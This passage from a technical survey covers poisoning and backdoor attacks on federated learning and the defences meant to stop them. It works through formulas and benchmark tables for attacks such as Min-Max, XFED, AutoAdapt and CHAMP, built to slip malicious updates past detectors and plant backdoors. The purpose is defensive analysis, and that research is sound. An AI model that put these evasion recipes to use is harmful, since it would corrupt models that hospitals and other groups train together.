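The proofs in both papers cover stronger attackers than these, ones who know the rule, see the honest data or updates, and work together. But the proofs guarantee only that the error is limited, and only when their assumptions hold. Later attackers exploited the remaining error and cases where the assumptions fail.

### One round with seven participants

Suppose a model has a single weight. Five honest participants return 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0, and two attackers also take part. The server again drops values more than 0.5 from the median before averaging.

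If both attackers send −100, the median of the seven values is 0.9. The server drops the two extreme values, and the mean stays at 1.0. If both send 0.4, the median is again 0.9, but both values lie just within the limit, so the server keeps them and the mean falls to 5.8/7, or about 0.83. The server would have dropped them if the attackers' values had not lowered the median from 1.0.

The table applies the other rules to the same round. The trimmed mean removes two values at each end, and Krum assumes two attackers.

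| Rule | Both send −100 | Both send 0.4 | Both send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −27.9 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Drop values more than 0.5 from the median | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tied) | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tied) | 0.8 |

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can pick the most effective column. Sending 0.4 works best against the filter but gains nothing against Krum. Sending two copies of the lowest honest value, 0.8, barely moves the filtered average, but Krum picks that value because it favors values close to others. Against the median and the trimmed mean, all the attacks here have the same effect, including sending −100.

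Knowing the honest updates matters most when the attacker is close to a limit. Attackers who guess too low and send 0.3 have no effect, because the filter drops both values. If they send a safer 0.5, the mean falls to 0.86, and the attack has a sixth less effect than it could have had.

A drop from 1.0 to 0.83 may do little harm. If the numbers are steps towards a better model, the model still moves in the right direction, only slightly less far. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the direction reverses. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way, even though the server has chosen an honest participant's value. If the honest values were 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, which are equally spread out, the same attack would leave the median at a harmless 0.9. The danger depends on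 how much the honest values differ relative to their mean, much as in Krum's condition.

The paper uses this to attack Krum. Every attacker sends $-\varepsilon \bar{v}$, a small step directly opposite the mean $\bar{v}$ of the honest updates. When honest updates are widely scattered, a short vector near zero is closer to most of them than they are to one another, so Krum selects it. The analysis assumes attackers can see every honest update.

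### Attacks designed to pass these rules

Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg built their attack, which they presented in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), on small changes to every weight. For each weight $j$ the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest updates, and all send

$$a_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f}$$

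The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. The formula sets the malicious value so that the attackers and the honest participants whose values lie further out together form a majority. The median then falls at the malicious value or beyond it.

With 24 attackers among 50 participants, only two honest updates need to be further from the mean than the attackers' updates, and $z$ is about 1.43. With ten attackers, 16 of the 40 honest updates must be further out, and $z$ falls to 0.25. The attack therefore weakens quickly as the attackers' share shrinks.

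Krum, by contrast, is vulnerable because a model has so many weights that even the best honest update will be far from the mean in some of them, as *A Little Is Enough* points out. Suppose honest updates vary independently by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights. The average squared distance between two honest updates is $2d\sigma^2$, while the average between the malicious update and an honest one is $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. For any $z$ below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates, by this measure, than they are to each other.

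The attackers can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by training honestly on their own data, without reading the honest participants' updates. A few corrupted participants are enough for this against Krum, and only one has to submit the malicious update, because Krum selects a single update.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed their attack around the server's rule. In the version for Krum, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attackers first train honestly and note for each weight whether it would rise or fall. They record this as $s_j = 1$ or $-1$, and propose the model

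$$w^{\text{mal}} = w_t - \lambda s$$

which moves every weight the same distance $\lambda$ the wrong way. They then run Krum themselves on their honest models and the malicious one, looking for a $\lambda$ at which Krum selects the malicious model. If the search fails, they add more malicious copies. They have to know the rule and pool their own data and updates. Attackers who don't know the rule choose one at random and attack that.

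Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed Min-Max, which needs no knowledge of the rule. The attackers start from the honest mean $\bar{g}$ and move in a harmful direction $p$, for example directly opposite to $\bar{g}$:

$$g^{\text{mal}} = \bar{g} + \gamma p, \qquad \max_j \lVert g^{\text{mal}} - g_j \rVert \;\le\; \max_{j,k} \lVert g_j - g_k \rVert$$

Attackers use the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A server that rejected the malicious update for its distance would also have to reject some honest ones. The formula uses the honest updates, but attackers may substitute updates from the participants they control.

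In the round with seven participants, Min-Max gives 0.8. Against the filter, this lowers the mean by only 0.06, a third of the drop that attackers who knew the rule achieved with 0.4. The attack can do more damage when the model has many weights. If honest updates scatter in all directions, a malicious update can lie about as far from the mean as a typical honest one. The malicious errors still shift the average because they all point the same way and add up, while the honest errors largely cancel.

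### Why differences between honest participants help the attacker

The filter in the example must accept a range of values because honest participants return different values. If all five had returned exactly 1.0, the server could have rejected any other value.

Some disagreement is due to chance. Yin and colleagues show that even when $n$ participants draw their data from the same source, with $s$ examples each, no rule can guarantee an error below roughly

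$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. The first comes from the attackers, who can hide in the random error of a single participant, which is about $1/\sqrt{s}$. A hundred times as many examples per participant would reduce both terms tenfold. For one well-behaved class of learning problems, the trimmed mean comes as close to this limit as any rule can, apart from those factors.

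More data does not help when participants differ in kind. A children's hospital and a cancer centre would still have different patients after collecting a million records each. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a limit for this case. The unavoidable error, measured by the squared length of the gradient that remains, is at least of order

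$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ from their mean.

A small example shows where such a limit comes from. Eight participants send 1.0 and two send 0. If all ten are honest and the two have unusual data, the right answer is 0.8. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 1.0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any single answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

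In general, let a share $\delta$ of the participants lie at a distance $\Delta$ from the rest. The two possible answers differ by $\delta\Delta$, so the server's error is at least $\delta\Delta/2$ in one case. If everyone is honest, $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)\Delta^2$, and the squared error is at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

which grows with both quantities, as the theorem says. A cleverer way of comparing updates can't remove this error. To do better, the server needs information from somewhere else.

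A server that responds to attacks by trusting only the most typical updates loses information from unusual participants. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) measured this loss using images of colon tissue divided among 20 simulated participants. With no attackers, plain averaging reached an accuracy of 77.6% and Krum only 45.5% when the participants' data differed. When their data were similar, averaging reached 78.8% and Krum 69.5%. Krum uses one participant's update per round, and when the data differ, no single participant represents the group.

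### The benchmark of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks and defences in 2,040 combinations. They trained one network on handwritten digits and a larger one on small colour photographs. They divided the data among participants either evenly or with different mixtures of classes. The table shows accuracy under five attacks, averaged over the defences, for the version of federated learning in which participants send a gradient after every step.

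| Attack | Digits, similar data | Digits, differing data | Photographs, similar data | Photographs, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 52.1% | 42.8% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| Fang | 67.6% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 29.1% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |

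The two attacks that keep their updates within the spread of honest ones do much more damage when that spread is wide. On digits, A Little Is Enough and Min-Max lowered accuracy by 8 and 10 points when participants had similar data, and by 62 and 66 points when they didn't. The pattern on photographs was the same but much weaker. Random noise did less damage on digits when the data differed, which makes sense because it isn't designed to resemble honest updates.

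Averaged over all the settings for photographs, random noise did about as much damage as Fang's attack, leaving accuracies of 50.3% and 50.5%. These averages don't show that knowledge and adaptation are worthless, because an attack can do well on average over 17 defences by wrecking the weakest of them. Several of the defences also look for particular patterns in the updates instead of using a robust statistic such as the median. Zhang and colleagues note that Krum and the median can deal with noise and sign flipping effectively. An attacker facing a particular server cares about the best attack on that server's rule, which the average over defences doesn't identify.

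They attribute the poor results of A Little Is Enough on photographs to the small $z$ its formula produced, and say the attack needs tuning by hand. Carlini and colleagues' objection to testing with default settings applies here too.

The older rules did badly. Averaged over all the attacks on digits, accuracy was 62.4% with plain averaging, 58.4% with Krum, 59.1% with the trimmed mean and 72.5% with the median. On photographs, all three older rules did better than plain averaging, but Krum did so by only three percentage points.

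FLTrust was the best defence on average for both datasets, keeping accuracy at 92.0% on digits and 72.0% on photographs. Its server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to participants whose updates point the same way. The clean data provide information that the server could not get by comparing participants' updates with each other. The defence therefore depends on the operator being able to obtain clean data that resemble the participants' data.

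### XFED: attackers who share nothing

In the attacks of 2019 to 2021, malicious participants usually pool their information and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, ask what attackers could do without communicating with each other. They imagine malware that infects many phones and works separately on each one. The malware can read the phone's data and training code and each version of the shared model, but not the server's rule or anyone else's update.

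In every round, each copy of the malware does the following.

1. It trains honestly and obtains a result $\phi$.
2. It takes the opposite direction, $\psi = -\phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$.
3. For each weight, it looks at how much the shared model has changed from round to round so far, and computes the median change and the typical deviation from that median.
4. It adds four times this deviation to the median for every weight, and uses the length of the resulting vector as its step size, $\mu$.
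5. It sends $\phi + \mu\psi$.

The third and fourth steps substitute for knowledge of the honest updates. The change in the shared model shows how far the server's rule has recently let the model move, so the attacker can choose an update of similar size. XFED is therefore adaptive in that it uses the released weights, although the attacker knows nothing about the defence.

Mouri and colleagues compared the newer attack with older ones and gave the older ones more information. A Little Is Enough and Min-Max could use the updates of all the compromised participants, and Fang could also use the aggregation rule. The table shows by how many points each attack reduced accuracy when attackers made up 20% of the participants.

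| Data and rule | XFED | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain average | 81.4 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 85.2 |
| Digits, median | 12.2 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
| Digits, Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Photographs, median | 26.1 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 34.6 |
| Photographs, trimmed mean | 51.2 | 38.6 | 16.0 | 52.4 |
| Photographs, Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 12.6 |

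XFED did more damage than Min-Max in every row and more than A Little Is Enough in all but one. Attackers evidently don't have to communicate to be dangerous. But they aren't fully independent, because the malware's author gave every copy the same goal and method, and the server sends them all the same model.

Knowing the aggregation rule still seems to help an attacker. Against the median and the trimmed mean, Fang's attack lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points more than XFED did, though it did worse than XFED against Multi-Krum. In the first row, which has no filter, not knowing this can weaken an attack. Attackers using A Little Is Enough or Min-Max still limit their updates to avoid being filtered, while Fang's attackers know they can send any update.

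These comparisons don't isolate how much an attacker gains from knowing the rule, because the attacks also differ in direction and step size. A better test would run the same attack twice, once with knowledge of the rule and once without it.

XFED had a much larger lead against some newer defences. When FLAME, which groups similar updates and limits their size, protected a model trained on digits, XFED lowered accuracy by 79 points and Min-Max by 34. FLTrust limited the loss from XFED to 7 points, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the operator can collect a small trusted dataset. They warn that the dataset's mix of classes matters a great deal. In one experiment, making the mix more lopsided reduced the model's accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%. Where no such dataset exists, they suggest Multi-Krum, provided attackers make up less than 20% of participants.

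### PoCQ: attackers who see more than the protocol allows

Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ for hospitals that train a model together without a central server. Each participant first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its update, and reveals the update only after everyone has published a fingerprint, so an attacker can't tailor its update to the honest ones from the same round. A committee of four to six participants then checks each update against the others its members hold.

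The members check the update's size and direction. For each of the model's four weight matrices (blocks of weights), they compare the size of the update with the median size. They reject the update if its size is more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median in at least two matrices. They also reject it if it points clearly against the typical direction.

Abed and colleagues ran three attacks with access to every honest update from the current round, even though the protocol would have hidden these updates from attackers. They did this to measure the defence against the strongest versions of the attacks. The table shows results for 20 participants with differing data, four of whom were attackers.

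| Attack | Sees honest updates | Poisoned updates excluded | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Random noise | no | 93% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Sign flipping | no | 91% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | yes | 0% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Min-Max | yes | 5% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Fang | yes | 7.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

The informed attackers almost always escaped detection. Updates from A Little Is Enough were closer to the typical direction than honest updates were, with an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.69 against 0.23. But the informed attackers did little harm, even to a server with no defence. Sign flipping, which uses no information about other participants, lowered the undefended model's accuracy by almost ten points. The informed attackers were hard to detect because they kept their updates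 within the honest range. With this share of attackers among the participants, that also limited the harm they could do.

No run withheld the extra knowledge, so it is unclear how much it helped the attacks. Including it is useful for judging the defence, because an attack that does little damage with information that the protocol hides will probably not do much more without it.

Abed and colleagues found that attackers did much more damage to PoCQ when they all pushed in the same direction. With 11 of 20 participants sending independent random noise, PoCQ still reached 73.1% accuracy. Under sign flipping, its accuracy was 77.6% with eight attackers but only 13.2% with ten. Attackers who push the same way can control the median that the committee uses as its reference, and PoCQ then rejects 96% of the honest updates.

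An attacker can also know the honest updates without knowing the defence. A Little Is Enough and Min-Max take no account of PoCQ's limits, and Fang's attack optimises against an assumed aggregation rule. PoCQ tolerates one matrix of any size, because rejection requires two outside the limits. An attacker who knew this could make a huge change to a single matrix, at right angles to the typical direction, which should pass both checks and enter the average at full size. None of the five attacks does this. The random noise that PoCQ reliably catches is added to every weight, so it can push several matrices over the limit at once.

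## Federated learning: backdoors planted by attackers who watch the shared model

An attacker can learn more from one round by planting a backdoor than by trying to make the shared model less accurate overall, because accuracy also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose a malicious client wants the model to classify any photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner as a ship. The client keeps 200 such photographs and runs them through every model the server sends out. If the model classifies three of them as ships before the client submits a poisoned update and four afterwards, the server probably discarded the update. If the number rises to 60, the server accepted it. The client can then decide whether to make its next update look more like an honest client's or strengthen the backdoor.

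The server can't withhold this information from its clients, but the signal is often faint. Averaging over ten clients cuts the effect of a single update to a tenth, honest training can undo part of a backdoor, and a rule like the median doesn't accept or reject whole updates. A backdoor may already have changed the model slightly while the number of ships is still three.

Researchers have usually tested defences against a simpler adaptive attacker, who knows the defence's design but never checks whether an update got through.

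### A fixed balance between attack and stealth

The usual definition of this attacker comes from Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues' *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). The malicious client trains on the weighted sum of two losses that Szeląg and colleagues also use:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{stealth}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ covers both clean and triggered images, and $L_{\text{stealth}}$ is the penalty for looking abnormal to the detector. The attacker fixes $\alpha$ before training starts.

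Krauß, König and colleagues, in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a paper for the 2024 NDSS security conference, argue that this attacker is too weak to test a defence properly. Dividing the loss by $\alpha$ helps to show why:

$$\frac{L}{\alpha} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, L_{\text{stealth}}$$

The fraction is the weight given to stealth, and it stays the same throughout training. It is about 2.3 when $\alpha$ is 0.3, and 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Too little weight leaves the update conspicuous and too much spoils the backdoor, so the attacker has to try several values of $\alpha$. Training also keeps favouring stealth after the model is inconspicuous enough for the detector to accept, which is all the attacker needs. A defence may therefore pass the test only because the researchers chose $\alpha$ badly.

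### AutoAdapt: the defence's limits as constraints

Krauß and colleagues' replacement, AutoAdapt, treats the detector's limits as conditions that the malicious model must meet. The attacker controls several clients and first trains honest models on their data. The lowest and highest values of these models on each of the detector's measures give a permitted range. If the measure is the cosine distance $c(w)$ between the client's model and the shared one, the attacker's problem is

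$$\min_w\; L_{\text{task}}(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{\min} - c(w) \le 0, \qquad c(w) - c_{\max} \le 0$$

Every further measure adds two conditions, and so does every layer of the network that the detector checks separately.

AutoAdapt solves the problem with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for turning conditions into penalties that adjust themselves. If condition $j$ has the form $h_j(w) \le 0$, the client minimises

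$$L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j \Big(\max\big(0,\; \mu_j + \rho\, h_j(w)\big)^2 - \mu_j^2\Big)$$

and after each step it updates the multipliers:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mu_j + \rho\, h_j(w) & \text{if } h_j(w) \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } h_j(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

While the model violates condition $j$, the penalty pushes it back with strength $\mu_j + \rho h_j$. Suppose honest models have cosine distances between 0.40 and 0.50, the malicious model is at 0.60, $\rho$ is 10 and $\mu$ starts at zero. The model exceeds the upper limit by 0.10, so the push has strength 1. If the excess stays at 0.10, $\mu$ grows by 1 at each step, and the push rises to 2 and then 3. Once the distance falls below 0.50, $\mu$ returns to zero and training can strengthen the backdoor freely again. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the right pressure, only to choose a large enough $\rho$.

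In the main tests, nine of 20 clients were malicious and tried to make a model trained on small colour photographs classify green cars as birds. When only one measure had to stay within a range, AutoAdapt met the conditions within four to seven small batches of training data. The hardest test imposed ranges on two measures in each of seven layers, for 28 conditions in all. AutoAdapt needed two to four passes through the client's data and narrowly missed two conditions. The older method left at least one layer conspicuous at every $\alpha$ that Krauß and colleagues tried.

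They also report that AutoAdapt is 15 times faster than the older method, taking 14.6 seconds instead of 229. The 229 seconds include nine training runs with different values of $\alpha$. A single run took 25.5 seconds, so most of the speedup comes from not having to search for $\alpha$.

Krauß and colleagues then attacked four defences. The first clusters models by cosine distance with HDBSCAN. Before the attackers adapted, it separated the malicious models from the honest ones. Afterwards it removed only one model, an honest one, and the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images. The attack also got past FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates all push the last layer in the same direction. Krum and Multi-Krum selected only poisoned models, and the backdoor again always worked.

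The results for Krum are weak evidence about the effect of adaptation. Krum's guarantee covers at most eight attackers among 20, and this test had nine. In a very similar set-up, *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* reports that the same kind of backdoor, without adaptation, worked on 80% of triggered images under Krum and 100% under Multi-Krum. FoolsGold, by contrast, had reduced the unadapted backdoor to 0%, so getting past it was a gain from adaptation.

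AutoAdapt's attacker knows the server's code and recalculates the permitted ranges from each new model, but doesn't use the outcome of earlier attempts. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule has to find its limits another way.

### CHAMP: reading the outcome from the next model

CHAMP (Chameleon Poisoning), the attack in *Stealth by Conformity*, uses the shared model to find those limits without access to the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates. The malicious client measures its progress with a detector instead of the count of successful triggered images used in the ship example. The detector is supposed to reveal a backdoor earlier. In each round, the client takes the following steps.

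1. It divides its data into six parts and puts the trigger on 30%, 20% and 10% of the images of the source class (dogs, in the example) in three of them. The other three stay clean.
2. It trains a small reference model on each part.
3. It runs triggered images through all six models and trains a simple classifier to tell the outputs of the poisoned models from those of the clean ones.
4. It runs triggered images through the new shared model and lets the classifier judge the outputs. The share that looks poisoned is the signal $v_t$, a number between 0 and 1.
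5. It averages the signal over the last $k$ rounds and sets the weight of the camouflage:

$$\alpha_t = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{last } k \text{ rounds}} v_i, \qquad L_t = L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{prox}}$$

$L_{\text{pois}}$ is small when the backdoor works, and $L_{\text{prox}}$ is small when the client's model stays close to the last shared model. If the average signal is 0.1, the camouflage has a weight of 0.9. If the server then starts accepting the attacker's updates and the average rises to 0.8, the weight falls to 0.2 and training can concentrate on the backdoor. If the server blocks the attacker again, the signal drops and the weight rises. The balance therefore changes with the results, whereas Bagdasaryan's attacker fixes it beforehand.

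The experiments had ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. Training ran for 50 rounds on small greyscale pictures of clothing and 100 rounds on small colour photographs. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel white square. The baseline was a client that simply trained on poisoned data and sent the result. The table gives attack success rates at the end of training.

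| Defence | Clothing, plain poisoning | Clothing, CHAMP | Photographs, plain poisoning | Photographs, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 99.2% | – | 50.6% | – |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
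| RLR | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| RFA | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

Bulyan selects updates much as Krum does, then takes their trimmed mean. AlignIns rejects updates that point in an unusual direction, and RLR reduces the influence of clients whose updates move the model in a different direction from the others'. RFA takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

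CHAMP raised the attack's success rate by about 47 percentage points on average across nine defences. The average gain was 82 points against Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, AlignIns and RLR, but 2.5 against the other four. Two of those four, RFA and FoolsGold, had barely hindered the plain attack, so CHAMP had little room to improve on it. FoolsGold looks for groups of colluding clients, and this test had only one attacker.

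The median and the trimmed mean held up better against CHAMP than the more selective rules. These two rules may let only part of an update into the model, and *Stealth by Conformity* suggests that this makes the feedback hard for the attacker to interpret. Krum, by contrast, uses a single client's model without averaging it with others. Once CHAMP got past Krum, the backdoor worked on every photograph containing the trigger, about twice the rate the plain attack achieved with no defence.

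Under Krum, the attack lowered accuracy on clean pictures of clothing from 88.2% to 81.7%, a drop an operator might notice. In most other cases, accuracy on clean data changed by less than two points.

### How much of the gain comes from feedback

Unlike the baseline, CHAMP adds camouflage and uses feedback to adjust the camouflage's weight. *Stealth by Conformity* doesn't test the same camouflage with a fixed weight, so its main comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from feedback, and a large part could come from camouflage alone.

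The choice of distance for $L_{\text{prox}}$ also matters. The paper tried three and reports results for the one that suited each defence, although an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can't make that choice. Using one of them, the Huber loss, against every defence lowers the average gain on photographs from 43 to 38 points. Cosine similarity did much worse. Even with the same feedback, the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of triggered photographs under Krum and 1.5% under Multi-Krum, no better than plain poisoning, so feedback evidently couldn't make up for a distance that didn't suit the defence.

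Some evidence suggests that feedback helps once the camouflage fits. In one experiment, the client set $\alpha_t$ by the attack's measured success rate instead of the classifier's signal. The measured rate stayed near zero for a long time, which kept the camouflage near full weight. The updates got past the defences after relatively few rounds, but they planted little of the backdoor. When it used the classifier's signal, the client detected that its updates were getting in, reduced the camouflage and achieved a higher success rate.

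The camouflage barely changed in the run with the poorer signal, so that run is close to the missing test with a fixed weight of 1. The experiment can't rule out that a fixed weight of 0.5 would have done as well as CHAMP. But the weights CHAMP reached varied with the defence and the trigger, and were high for the median and mostly low for Krum. An attacker who knew the rule could search for a good fixed weight by simulating the server, while one who didn't could use feedback to set the weight without that search.

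An attacker can also use the current model to look ahead. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, let the malicious client simulate the next few rounds, with its own clean data standing in for the other clients' data. It then chooses the update $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ that works best over the simulated models $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$:

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{mal}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_i) + L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i) \Big)$$

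The baseline attacker sees the same model but considers only the immediate effect, so this comparison isolates the value of looking ahead. In a test on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, where the attacker took part in every round for a limited period, looking ahead raised the backdoor's average accuracy from the first attack onwards from 12.2% to 29.4%. On photographs the increase was much smaller, from 64.7% to 67.3%. The server limited the size of each update, and Wen and colleagues note that the attack doesn't break other kinds of defence.

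### MESAS: six measures at once

A server can resist an attacker who imitates honest updates by checking so many properties that matching honest updates on one makes the attacker's update differ on another. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* introduced such a defence, MESAS, in 2023. For the whole model and for each layer, the server measures how far a client's model has moved from the shared one (Euclidean distance) and in what direction (cosine distance). It also counts how many weights have increased, measures the variance of the weights, and records the smallest and largest change to any single weight.

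For each measure, MESAS finds the median over all clients and compares the values above it with those below. If nobody is attacking, the two sets of values should be similar. When statistical tests find a significant difference in mean, variance or distribution, or a value is an extreme outlier, the server divides the clients into two groups and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until the tests find nothing more.

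The attackers in the tests used a stronger version of Bagdasaryan's loss,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \cdots)$$

in which the factors $\lambda_i$ bring all the stealth losses up to the same scale. The attackers could also replace parts of the malicious model with weights from an honestly trained one. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after a single attacked round, with nine malicious clients out of 20, on a model that had already gone through 50 honest rounds.

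| Defence | No adaptation | More poisoned data, last layer from an honest model | Euclidean distance adapted | Clients with very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 63.5% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| FoolsGold | 1.9% | 63.5% | 1.9% | 76.0% |
| Krum | 83.5% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.1% | 65.4% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 45.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
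| MESAS | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

FoolsGold shows the danger of testing with the wrong adaptation. It checks only the last layer, so an attacker can defeat it by copying that layer from an honest model, while adapting the Euclidean distance has no effect. FLTrust, which did well against attacks on accuracy, failed in two of the four tests even though its server had clean data.

MESAS also removed five other types of backdoor, or reduced them to below 4%, in tests without adaptation. Its worst side effect was excluding 81% of the honest updates while keeping the attackers out, in a test of a backdoor that leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. Its developers could not reproduce this deliberately, and attribute it to one unusual honest client in a round with almost as many attackers as honest participants. They also note that a new kind of task may require different significance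 levels for the statistical tests.

When MESAS's developers tried to evade it themselves, they adapted both distances and the smallest and largest changes, but the attack then became visible in the variance and the number of increased weights. In a few experiments they also adapted the variance, which greatly reduced accuracy, but they never managed to adapt the number of increased weights. Training adjusts weights by following a gradient, and this number has no gradient to follow because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't alter the count.

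A missing gradient gives a defence little security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes defences that remain vulnerable even though their gradients are unavailable or misleading. An attacker on MESAS might train with a smooth approximation of the count, or edit the update after training. Reversing the signs of the update's smallest changes would alter the count but not the size of any change. It would take an experiment to find out whether an attacker could reverse enough signs without damaging the backdoor or disturbing the other measures.

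Krauß and colleagues did not try AutoAdapt on MESAS. It would have been a natural next test, since AutoAdapt handles many measures at once and two of its authors also designed MESAS. The 28 conditions that AutoAdapt met came from only two measures, the cosine and Euclidean distances. The nine defences in *Stealth by Conformity* don't include MESAS either, so that experiment doesn't show how MESAS would perform against an attacker who uses feedback.

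### Hammer and Anvil: leaving the attacker no room

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, started from a more powerful attacker, who knows the defence with all its settings and sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. This attacker looks for the largest step towards the backdoor that the defence will still accept. Against Krum, the attacker mixes the malicious update $w_m$ with the mean of the honest ones, $w_b$:

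$$w' = \kappa\, w_m + (1-\kappa)\, w_b, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r}{\lVert w_b - w_m \rVert}$$

The distance $r$ is one and a half times the lowest Krum score, divided by the number of honest clients among the malicious update's nearest neighbours. When one of the 20 clients was malicious, Krum selected its update in every round. The malicious share, $\kappa$, stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Clean accuracy improved because the mixture contained the average of the honest updates, while Krum normally passes on only one client's update.

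The attackers didn't need all of this knowledge. A defence that limits the size of updates fails if attackers scale their updates exactly to the limit, which requires knowing only the limit. Another rule, the median of means, divides the clients into random groups and takes the median of the groups' averages. Two malicious clients defeated it by sending oversized updates, again without using honest clients' updates. CHAMP broke Krum on the same photographs with one malicious client in ten, using only the shared model. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but Krum clearly fails even when the attacker can't see honest updates.

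Fenaux and colleagues' defence combines two methods with opposite weaknesses. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust aggregation works best when $\delta$ is large and the attackers stand out. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean data works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easier to erase. If aggregation stops every attack with $\delta > \delta_1$ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta < \delta_2$, attackers can succeed only in the range

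$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

When $\delta_2$ exceeds $\delta_1$, this range is empty, and the paper claims that with the right settings the combination must stop any attack. But it doesn't show that such settings exist for a real model. It also describes an attack by a single distance, even though two updates of equal size can point in different directions, and one of the resulting backdoors may be much harder to erase than the other.

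The best combination was Krum+, which uses Krum during training and then fine-tunes the model. During fine-tuning, the server repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and limits the size of each gradient. The table shows how often a backdoor triggered by a small patch worked when the server had 2,000 clean photographs for fine-tuning.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Krum only | Fine-tuning only | Krum+ | Clean accuracy with Krum+ |
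|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 11.7% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 10.9% | 75.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 91.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 76.0% |

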